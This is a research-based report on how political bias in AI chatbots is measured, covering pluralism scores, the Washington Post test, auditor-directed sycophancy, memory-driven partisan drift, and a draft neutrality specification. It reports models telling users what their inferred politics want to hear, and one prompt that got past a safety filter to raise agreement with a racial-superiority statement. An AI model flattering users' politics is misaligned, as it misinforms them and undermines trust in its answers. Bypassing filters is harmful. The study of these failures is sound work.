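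### Counting the views an answer includes

An answer can please both sides and still leave out most of what people think. A different measure, Overton pluralism, counts these omissions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) used the term for a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public treats as reasonable at a given time.

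Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 of them from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. For each of three questions, a participant wrote their view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's score on a question is the fraction of viewpoints its answer covers.

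The participants had six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents the 61% who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5% who want some regulation but affirm the Second Amendment, and leaves out the other four groups. Its score is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which gives the same answer about 0.66.

The two measures can easily give different results for the same answer. The answer in this example would probably fail on equal approval, because committed supporters of gun rights would find little of their own thinking in it. An answer with one good paragraph for each side might win equal approval but cover only two or three of the six viewpoints.

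The models' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. High scores are hard to reach, partly because the measure gives a viewpoint with 5% support the same weight as one with 61%.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with less perceived slant tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). They suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that omits minority views. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, covered the most viewpoints on the political questions but had the second-largest slant in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ranking. The explanation is plausible, but the data cover only seven models. If slant and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about 36% of the time.

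Stray and colleagues object that a score that counts viewpoints rises with every perspective a model adds, even though a new paragraph may annoy another group or make the answer tedious. The objection is somewhat overstated, since participants rate how well an answer represents them, and a long list may represent everyone badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a second check, validity, which is the share of an answer's perspectives that people actually support. An answer that covers four of six real viewpoints and adds four that nobody holds would have 67% coverage but only 50% validity. The paper also notes that the list of viewpoints depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

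These surveys are slow, so developers would like an AI model to predict what people will say. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. Comparing the human and predicted scores they publish for all eight models on the political questions gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Under the predicted scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Free Systems reports that Hall's team also found that AI judgments of slant often differ from people's.

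Newer models may predict better, but a large AI company could also afford to run a survey the size of PARETO's for every major release, even counting recruitment fees and researchers' time. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that large surveys cost too much to run regularly, but the PARETO participants received $2.25 to $3.00 each, or about $17,000 to $22,000 in total.

### Pleasing people without informing them

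People can approve of an answer that misinforms them. Hall concedes that users may consider an answer neutral when it is wrong, and that a correct answer may not seem neutral to them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt users' approval, finding that their ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. PARETO reduces this problem by hiding the model's name, but a survey of people who know they are using Grok or Claude would not.

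Stray and colleagues reply that they tested disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect the two sides to check each other. Supporters of gun control would mark an answer down if its paragraph for gun rights contained a misleading statistic, and supporters of gun rights would mark it down if that paragraph were weak. An answer could then earn high approval from both sides only by making an honest and strong case for each. In support, they cite research in which political motives helped people check facts, but they leave testing whether their own criterion promotes accuracy to future work.

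If both sides must approve an answer, each should catch some errors that favour the other, at least when it knows enough to notice them. They are much less likely to catch an error that both believe, or the omission of a fact that neither wants to hear. For example, if each side's preferred budget would increase the national debt, an answer that leaves this out could well win more approval from both. Requiring approval from both sides can also favour a vague answer over an accurate one when one side is mistaken about a fact, because the accurate answer loses approval on that side. Someone therefore has to decide which questions deserve balance before using approval to decide how to balance them.

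A chatbot can also win approval by telling users what they already think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover a narrower range of views when they have information about the user's beliefs. The PARETO scores suggest that a chatbot that gave every conservative the conservative answer and every liberal the liberal one would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. The difference would be 0.01, and both groups would approve of their answers more than the balanced one.

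Maximum equal approval rules out this trick because both sides must rate the same answer. But a company that surveyed its customers about the answers they had each received could report high and equal approval of a model that flatters everyone. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT drifted toward users' own parties, which suggests the risk is real.

A more direct test of whether a model informs people would measure how their opinions change. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents DeliberationBench, which takes its standard from deliberative polls. In such a poll, researchers survey a group of people, give them briefing materials and time to discuss the issue, and then survey them again. A chatbot does well if its influence on users' views resembles that of the poll on its participants. An answer that people dislike but learn from could therefore do well.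 However, the standard is only as neutral as the briefing materials, and political opponents would have to agree on those.

### Minorities within a side

A side's average approval can hide a minority that strongly disapproves of the answer. If nine in ten people on a side choose "agree" when asked whether they approve, and the tenth chooses "strongly disagree", the side's average is 0.675, about the same as the balanced answer's. On abortion, the side that wants it illegal in all or most cases includes people who would allow exceptions for rape and people who would allow none. A paragraph written for the first group could satisfy most of the side while ignoring the second group.

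Stray and colleagues respond that their definition already favours minorities, because it counts both sides equally whatever their size. If 20% of the public opposes a policy, the approval of that 20% counts as much as the approval of the other 80%. This protects a minority that forms one of the two sides, but not a minority within a side or people with a third position.

For those groups, Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides from survey data instead of assuming there are two. A method called proportionally representative clustering chooses k positions so that any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed representation. With four positions, a group needs 25% of the population to be guaranteed a place. Guaranteeing one to the 5% with the mixed view on gun control would take 20 positions, which leaves seven or eight words for each in a 150-word answer. Stray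 and colleagues accept that some positions must be left out, and compare this to how Wikipedia's editors exclude fringe views.

A rule that admits ideas by their number of supporters will admit harmful ones if enough people hold them, and an answer that repeats a harmful idea may spread it. Stray and colleagues think suppressing such ideas is usually worse, because a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

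Critics of formal equality, such as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, argue that where one group already dominates another, equal treatment reproduces the existing inequality. Stray and colleagues answer that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They therefore start from equal weights. They allow that unequal weights may sometimes be better but don't specify when, and political opponents would probably disagree about that too.

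## Why do tests of the same models give different results?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Eight months later, the Washington Post tested GPT-5.5, which was then the model behind ChatGPT's main free version. It reported that 80% of the model's answers to political questions contained only left-leaning arguments.

The results differ partly because OpenAI calculated its estimate over answers on every subject, while the Post asked only about politics. OpenAI attributes its low estimate partly to how rarely users send politically slanted queries.

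That probably explains only part of the difference. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's answers were about politics, the same share as in US conversations on Claude.ai, OpenAI's estimate would imply bias in fewer than 0.2% of political answers, still far below 80%. The rest of the difference must come from the questions, the instructions, the model version or the scoring.

### What the Washington Post measured

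The Post asked six models about contested policies, such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. It labelled each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
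|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

These percentages are based on 30 questions per model, so GPT-5.5's 80% is 24 answers, with a margin of error from about 63% to 90%. Grok's 40% and 33% are 12 and 10 answers, too close to show a lean in either direction, although The Decoder counts Grok among the models that skewed left.

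The labels record which arguments appear in an answer, but not whether the answer recommends one side. A model could mention both sides in every answer and still always recommend the liberal policy. A reader made this objection in a comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong of the Post's test.

The labels also depend on what counts as a right-leaning position. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini's answer included an argument for conquest, which was that it could strengthen the economy. An answer that simply opposed conquest counted as left-leaning, though most Republicans would presumably agree with it. OpenAI's grader, which requires coverage only of legitimate viewpoints, might not penalise that answer.

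### Thirty words or a full answer

The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The LessWrong critique repeated the test on two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
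| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit lowered the share by 18 points for GPT-5.5, and removing the other instructions lowered it by another 28. The author suspects the word "essay", since many essays argue for one side. The experiments on single sentences were too small to confirm this.

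Gemini covered both sides in 93% of its answers under the same 30-word limit, so the limit doesn't force a model to take one side. The Post's result is therefore informative about very short answers, which might matter to someone designing a voice assistant, but it is weak evidence about the longer answers that ChatGPT normally gives.

The last row of the table changes the questions rather than the instructions. The author kept only questions for which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one, which removed the question about conquering territory. Such a filter makes sense in a test of bias between the parties, but the 30% threshold was the author's choice, and a different one would have given a different result.

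Conservatives may distrust the critique because its author calls President Trump's account of AI bias false. But the author published the code and data, and also reports evidence of a left-wing lean. When two newer AI models rescored the answers in the last row for preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left-wing positions. OpenAI could quote 15.8% and a critic 72.6% for the same answers.

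### Who appears to be asking

A model's answers also depend on who the user appears to be. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) studies how sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, affects tests of political bias.

The researchers collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The multiple-choice questions came from a Pew Research Center political quiz, Pew's national opinion surveys, and the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. The surveys allowed the researchers to compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

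When told nothing about the user, all six models leaned left on all three sources. On 70–77% of the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question lowered that share to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, and every model was then closer to Republicans on most questions. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%.

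Törnberg and Schimmel compared the two shifts using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match another. The average shift was 0.081 to the right for the conservative user, about eight times the average leftward shift of 0.010 for the progressive user. Measured by number of questions, the rightward shift was only roughly three or four times the leftward one.

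Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this asymmetry to a ceiling. A model whose answers already side with Democrats on three questions out of four can't move much further left, but it has plenty of room to move right. They also argue that if training had made models resist conservative users, the most left-leaning models should have moved right the least, but those models moved the most (r = 0.80).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only six models and some correlation would arise automatically. If the conservative sentence brings every model to about the same position, the model that started furthest left has to move the furthest. All six models moved a long way to the right, which is better evidence against resistance.

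The researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when given no information about the user, 87% of the time for the progressive user and 19% of the time for the conservative user. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model responds to the kind of person who runs audits.

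The assumption that the user is an academic probably explains only a small part of the left-wing lean. When the user was presented as a retiree or an "ordinary American" filling in a survey, the answers moved right only about 7% as far as they did for the conservative Republican. If that assumption were the main cause, presenting the user as a retiree should have moved the answers further.

A model may also read the conservative sentence as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes. They recommend that auditors vary the user's stated identity and report how far the answers move, along with the usual score.

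### What a political questionnaire adds to the score

Törnberg and Schimmel cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that models' answers to political questionnaires depend on wording and framing, which gives researchers reason to doubt these questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much wording and framing affect the answers.

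Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each model they sampled 300 set-ups with different combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and order of options. They split the variance of a score C into two parts, where s is the set-up:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

E[Var(C | s)] is the model's uncertainty within one set-up, such as when it gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%. Var(E[C | s]) is how much the model's average score varies between set-ups. A tester who runs the quiz once gets a single score and can't estimate either part.

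Scores varied noticeably between set-ups. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. In chat, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised models' agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale.

If a tester always takes the model's most likely answer, the answers are the same every time, but Debevc and colleagues found that the uncertainty reappears as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen models' scores more consistent across set-ups, but it also moved them 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis, so more consistent scores aren't necessarily better measurements of the same position.

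The quiz's scoring can also mislead. Its formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of answers to the website. They found that a model that answers at random scores in the centre on average, so it can be mistaken for a moderate. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre for roughly this reason, since its individual answers pointed left no more often than chance. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end regardless of the statements' content.

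Törnberg and Schimmel found another imbalance in the same quiz. They classified 36 of its statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with statements scores further to the right. Most models still score on the left, which suggests that this imbalance reduces their measured lean.

The larger models in Debevc and colleagues' study also scored as left-libertarian on average across the 300 set-ups. A questionnaire can therefore show which way a model leans, but small differences between two models' scores mean little unless the testers used the same set-up.

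Some changes of wording don't affect a test's overall result. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a test in which models voted on parliamentary motions. Using synonyms and reordering clauses sometimes flipped a smaller model's vote, but the overall political pattern stayed the same.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the prompts. They asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly outside the United States, and then added arguments, reversed the question or translated it. The models kept the same position throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%). Translation had the largest effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models' answers tended to favor the side whose language the researchers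 used.

### Real accounts with a memory

Most tests start with an empty conversation, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy measured this effect in an audit of 160 ChatGPT users. A browser extension sent questions about Senate candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote, and the audit found a slight drift in the answers towards each user's own party.

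ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took the difference in slant between answers with and without memory and subtracted the difference between answers with the same setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which ones had used memory.

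Memory increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations on average, but some answers changed far more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the model recommended the Democratic candidate and its answer was rated −3.

Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation like this one. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Their analysis is preliminary, and they say the numbers may change.

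Averaging results across all users would hide the drift towards users' own parties, because shifts towards the Democrats offset shifts towards the Republicans. The audit may also understate personalisation, because a model can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

The drift is far smaller than the 28 to 62 points that Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the results don't contradict each other because the tests differed. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the user announced a party and the model had to choose one option. In the drift study, ChatGPT could only infer the participants' politics from past conversations, and it could answer at any length.

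### Another country and another task

The Chalmers-led study of Swedish politics, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), found that the models favoured no party, which seems to conflict with the American findings of a left-wing lean. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each combination had a neutral version, one in favour of the proposal and one against it, which gave 24,717 Swedish prompts for each model.

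OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test but the most balanced in this one. For 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts under the neutral wording were balanced or ambivalent. For 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts were one-sided in favour of the proposal. The reversal in the OpenAI model's results could have several causes, because it may have been a different version from the Post's, and it wrote in Swedish with room for several hundred words.

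Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model's texts from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (in favour) and compared the averages with the parties' positions on 97 proposals. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

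The models could still have a lean that the distance measure doesn't detect. The parties' positions were −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from each party would depend only on how strongly that party had answered.

The neutral wording may also have hidden a political lean. The researchers' example asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a text in favour, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The five models other than Grok supported both a progressive proposal to introduce a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and a conservative one to repeal the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). A model that supports most proposals will look centrist if the list contains similar numbers from the left and the right. Grok was more consistent, opposing the third gender (−0.46)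 and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92).

Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They suggest that political context explains the difference, since Sweden is generally further to the left. The same answer on health care or taxes could be left of centre in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. Both studies could then be right, but a buyer in one country couldn't rely on a test from the other.

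Results also depend on the task. In Denmark, researchers asked chatbots whom to vote for and found that all the most popular ones tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). A chatbot that writes a balanced essay about a tax may still name a party when a user asks whom to vote for.

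### Graders with different standards

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified all the Swedish texts, and Bruinsma and colleagues haven't finished checking its labels against human ones. A grader with a political lean could distort such a study's results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested for this with four AI judges that had different reported leanings.

The judges rated 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. One article in each pair came from Wikipedia and the other from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, which was also one of the judges.

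| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

A tester would conclude that Wikipedia and Grokipedia are both mostly biased if Claude were the only judge, but mostly neutral if DeepSeek were. Exact agreement among the judges was only 24%, but all four found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, and their ratings were usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were, not in which side they thought an article favoured. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar difference in standards between its Claude and GPT graders.

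Agreement among four models doesn't rule out a shared lean. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. To check, they removed the definition for a sample of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. But developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so all four models might rate its style as neutral even without the definition. The researchers haven't yet compared the models' ratings with people's.

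The choice of grader probably had little effect on the Post's result. The LessWrong critique used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the Post's answers again, and the new labels matched 178 of the 180 originals. Checking whether an answer contains a right-leaning argument takes much less judgement than deciding whether an article is fair.

### Which results actually conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions come from tests that measure different things.

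| Results | Do they conflict? | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figure of under 0.01% and the Post's 80% | Not directly | All ChatGPT use, compared with short answers to political questions |
| The Post's 80% and the critique's 15.8% for GPT-5.5 | No | The critique reproduced the Post's result, then changed the instructions and questions |
| Claude's even-handedness scores of 95% or more and the Post's 43% | No | Requests to argue each side, compared with open questions |
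| Left-wing lean in US tests and no favourite party in Sweden | Partly | A different political centre, and a measure that could hide a lean |
| Claude's and DeepSeek's ratings of the encyclopedias | On the amount of bias, but not on which encyclopedia has more | Different strictness |

The findings on Grok are harder to reconcile. Vlahos and colleagues note that some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model among eight. The results may differ because the tests cover different mixes of topics. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights but gave left-leaning answers on many other subjects, and in Sweden it differed from other models mainly on migration, crime and gender. A test with many questions about gender would then place Grok further right than one about health care. Scoring each topic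 separately would show whether this is the explanation.

It is unclear why the two tests of OpenAI's model gave different results, because the tests differ in language, answer length, task and possibly model version. Someone could narrow down the cause by giving one version of the model the Post's questions in English and Swedish, with and without the word limit.

On American questions, the findings agree more about the direction of the lean than about its size. Törnberg and Schimmel, the Post and the LessWrong critique all found that most of the models they tested leaned left by default, and many Democrats in the surveys of chatbot users also saw a left lean. Estimates of its size vary so much that a contract or law limiting slant would also have to specify the questions, the instructions, the apparent user and the grader.

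## What would a specification that both sides accept contain?

A neutrality specification that political opponents could both accept would have to define the test conditions, describe a good answer, and set out what happens after a bad one. No developer or government has adopted such a document, so the draft wording below is a proposal. It combines tests that researchers and companies have already run with Wikipedia's neutrality policy and the British rules for broadcasters, both of which opponents have fought over for years.

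### Two rulebooks already in use

Under Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, editors should present all significant views fairly and in proportion. The "due weight" rule sets that proportion by a view's prominence in reliable published sources, not by how many people hold it. A belief that a third of the public shares can therefore get one sentence, or none, if almost no reliable source supports it. Vlahos and colleagues turned the policy into eight requirements for their AI judges. For example, an article should keep facts apart from opinions, and should not exaggerate fringe views or state seriously contested claims as facts.

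Wikipedia editors who disagree argue on the article's discussion page and can invite uninvolved editors to comment. They look for a consensus based on Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. An elected Arbitration Committee disciplines editors who misbehave, but it generally doesn't rule on what an article should say. The outcome therefore depends on who takes part and which sources they consider reliable. In 2017, editors decided that the Daily Mail, a conservative British newspaper, was generally unreliable. They cited its record on accuracy, but a conservative can object that editors discard some of the right's sources before weighing views. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found Wikipedia somewhat more negative in tone about public figures on the right than about others.

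British broadcasters have a legal duty of "due impartiality", which the regulator Ofcom enforces. *Section five* of Ofcom's code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. On major controversies, a broadcaster must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight, but need not give them equal time.

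Viewers complain, Ofcom decides whether to investigate, and the broadcaster can challenge the outcome in court. In February 2024 the channel GB News showed Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answering questions from a studio audience. Ofcom found that the programme gave him a "mostly uncontested platform" ahead of an election, and fined the channel £100,000. GB News argued that it had planned programmes with other party leaders, and that Labour put its participation on hold when Ofcom announced the investigation, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). The High Court rejected the challenge on 4 December 2026, ruling that the channel should have made other arrangements. GB News is considering an appeal.

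Ofcom also faces legal action from the opposing side. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that in November a judge allowed the campaign group to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate the channel TalkTV over its coverage of trans people. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026), the broadcasting scholar Steven Barnett argues that the regulator is too lenient with GB News.

Complaints from both directions don't prove that a referee is fair, since the referee could be wrong both times. But British opponents can at least argue about the same text before the same court. However, the GB News judgment came 34 months after the broadcast, and a developer would probably replace a chatbot's model several times in that period.

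### Defining the claim and the sides

The clause on scope and version is the easiest to write:

The claim covers the named model version in the named product, with the published settings, languages and country. If any of these changes, the claim lapses until the developer repeats the test. The developer cannot excuse slant in its model by pointing to slant in other models or media.

Conservatives who complain about today's ChatGPT don't want OpenAI to answer with last year's score. Progressives worry about quiet changes like xAI's rewriting of Grok's system prompt in July 2025, which would have ended any claim under this clause. Developers would probably object, because they update their products constantly and can't run a full test each time. A short test for small updates and a full one for new models would address most of that objection.

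The last sentence of the clause is based on a British broadcasting case. The Russian channel RT argued that its viewers already knew the dominant media narrative and watched RT for the Russian perspective. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom declined to count that narrative as balance. If Ofcom had agreed with RT, any broadcaster could have justified its slant by pointing to a rival's, and AI developers could use the same defence.

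The clause on sides could say:

For each policy issue, the specification lists the opposing positions and the survey question used to distinguish them. A position qualifies if at least 10% of adults hold it, according to recent national surveys that both sides accepted in advance.

This protects each side against a developer that dismisses its views as fringe. Like the PARETO survey, it sorts people by their position on the issue instead of by party. Stray and colleagues describe this kind of criterion as based on "representing people, not ideas", nearly the opposite of Wikipedia's due weight. The 10% is only a starting point for negotiation, and people with rarer views will object to any threshold that excludes them.

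Naming the positions also prevents a model from presenting two speakers who agree as a debate. Ofcom's *Martin Daubney (standing in for Laurence Fox)* concerns a June 2023 GB News programme about small boats crossing the English Channel. The presenter gave his own views on immigration and interviewed the leader of the Reform Party, and Ofcom found a breach.

Some positions might have enough supporters to qualify for equal treatment but still not deserve it. Under the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, due impartiality did not require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". Most Americans would probably accept that wording but disagree about who is threatening democracy. A specification would therefore have to name the principles, for instance that an incumbent who loses a certified election leaves office.

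### How the model treats requests

The equal-help clause adapts the paired tests:

> When users ask, the model argues for either named position with similar depth and engagement, and makes the best use of the evidence available for each. It doesn't invent or omit evidence to make the two cases look equal.

Under this clause, a campaign volunteer on either side gets a usable speech. Its second sentence covers topics where the facts favour one side. The clause works best for disputes about values, because opponents often disagree about how strong the evidence is.

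On refusals, the draft has to cover both the gap and the excuse for it:

> The developer publishes its rules on harmful requests and applies them equally to matched requests. Before testing, reviewers from both sides rate how harmful the requests are. The developer then reports outright refusals, partial help and evasive answers separately for each side.

Conservatives could see whether the model declines their requests more often, and progressives could check that the developer hasn't closed the gap by letting the model write abuse. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a request is harmful, so testers could score the pairs of requests that both sides rate alike and publish the others as a separate, disputed set.

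Unrequested opinions have a close parallel in British broadcasting:

> The model doesn't volunteer a view on a named value dispute. If a user asks for its view, it responds the same way whatever the user's politics appear to be.

Ofcom's rule 5.4 bars a broadcaster from airing its own opinions on political controversies. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explains that the ban covers the licensed company, its officers and people with editorial responsibility, while presenters can express views under other rules. A chatbot is closer to the company than to a presenter, because its developer trains it and millions of users receive its answers. A similar clause for chatbots would protect progressives from Musk's opinions and conservatives from those of liberal executives in San Francisco. Some users will object that they want a frank answer. The clause also wouldn't prevent slant in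 the model's choice of facts.

Users who want a political perspective could still choose one:

> A user may ask for one-sided answers. The model labels them as one-sided, offers the same option for every named position and keeps the facts the same. It doesn't slant its answers to match the user's inferred politics.

Conservatives and socialists could then each have a debating coach from their own side. Ofcom requires broadcasters to signal a "personal view" programme at the outset and to represent other viewpoints in the programme or the series. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) offers a precedent for keeping the facts the same, stating that ChatGPT's customisation settings "don't change the facts". Critics can reasonably object that such answers reinforce what people already think, and that the label disappears once someone pastes the text elsewhere. The last sentence of the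 clause would ban the drift toward users' own parties that the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT.

### Which questions get balance, and which get a plain answer?

Most of the clauses above depend on a list of contested issues, and whoever writes that list can decide many political arguments in advance. Including "Is the climate warming?" would require the model to balance a well-established fact against its denial, while omitting "Should we tax carbon?" would allow the model to recommend a policy that half the country opposes.

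Three rules could generate the list. An expert-consensus rule requires the model to answer plainly wherever the relevant experts agree. A public-disagreement rule requires a balanced answer wherever large groups of the public disagree. A fact–value rule requires plain answers to factual questions and balanced answers to questions of value. The rules give different results for four test cases.

| Question | Expert consensus | Public disagreement | Facts and values |
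|---|---|---|---|
| Is the climate warming? | Plain yes | Both views, if enough people doubt it | Plain yes |
| Should the country tax carbon? | Probably yes, because most economists favour it | Both sides | Both sides |
| Does a minimum wage cost jobs? | No plain answer, because economists disagree | Both sides, whatever the size of the increase | A plain answer, which the evidence doesn't support |
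| What should the model call puberty blockers and hormones for minors? | "Gender-affirming care", the term many US medical associations use | Each side's term | No guidance |

#### Is the climate warming?

The public-disagreement rule fails here because it would give people who accept the evidence, including most progressives, an answer that treats a measured trend as a matter of opinion. It would also mislead anyone undecided. The other two rules produce a plain yes, which sceptics will dislike, but no specification that requires accuracy can avoid that. Sceptics could still ask for the best version of their own case under the equal-help clause.

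Calling a question settled can backfire, however. In March 2007, Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, in which contributors argued that human activity is not the main cause of global warming. Members of the public and a group that included scientists complained to Ofcom. The Independent reported that Ofcom decided due impartiality did not apply to the first four of the film's five parts, because they did not deal with a matter of political controversy. Ofcom's guidance now uses the science of man-made warming as its example of a "broadly settled" issue.

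Because the view was settled, a channel could attack it for most of a film without presenting it fairly. Ofcom found a breach of impartiality only in the fifth part. Accuracy rules offered little protection, since Ofcom (2008) described itself as "not a fact-finding tribunal" and examined only four aspects of the film as examples. It accepted that the film contained inaccuracies but did not find that they misled viewers enough to cause harm or offence.

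The ruling didn't end the argument either. Ofcom Swindle Complaint's *Press and Blog Coverage*, from the complainants' side, objects that Ofcom treated the science as both controversial and uncontroversial. Climate Audit's *Ofcom Decision* (2008), from a sceptical blog, calls the ruling a humiliating defeat for the complainants. When a specification for chatbots classes a fact as "settled", it should therefore require the model to state that fact accurately, as well as allowing it to leave out the other side.

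#### Should the country tax carbon?

The expert-consensus rule fails opponents of the tax, who in the United States are mostly conservatives. Economists can estimate how much a tax would cut emissions and what it would cost households, but their expertise doesn't determine how much people today should pay to protect people in the future, or how much voters should trust the government with the money.

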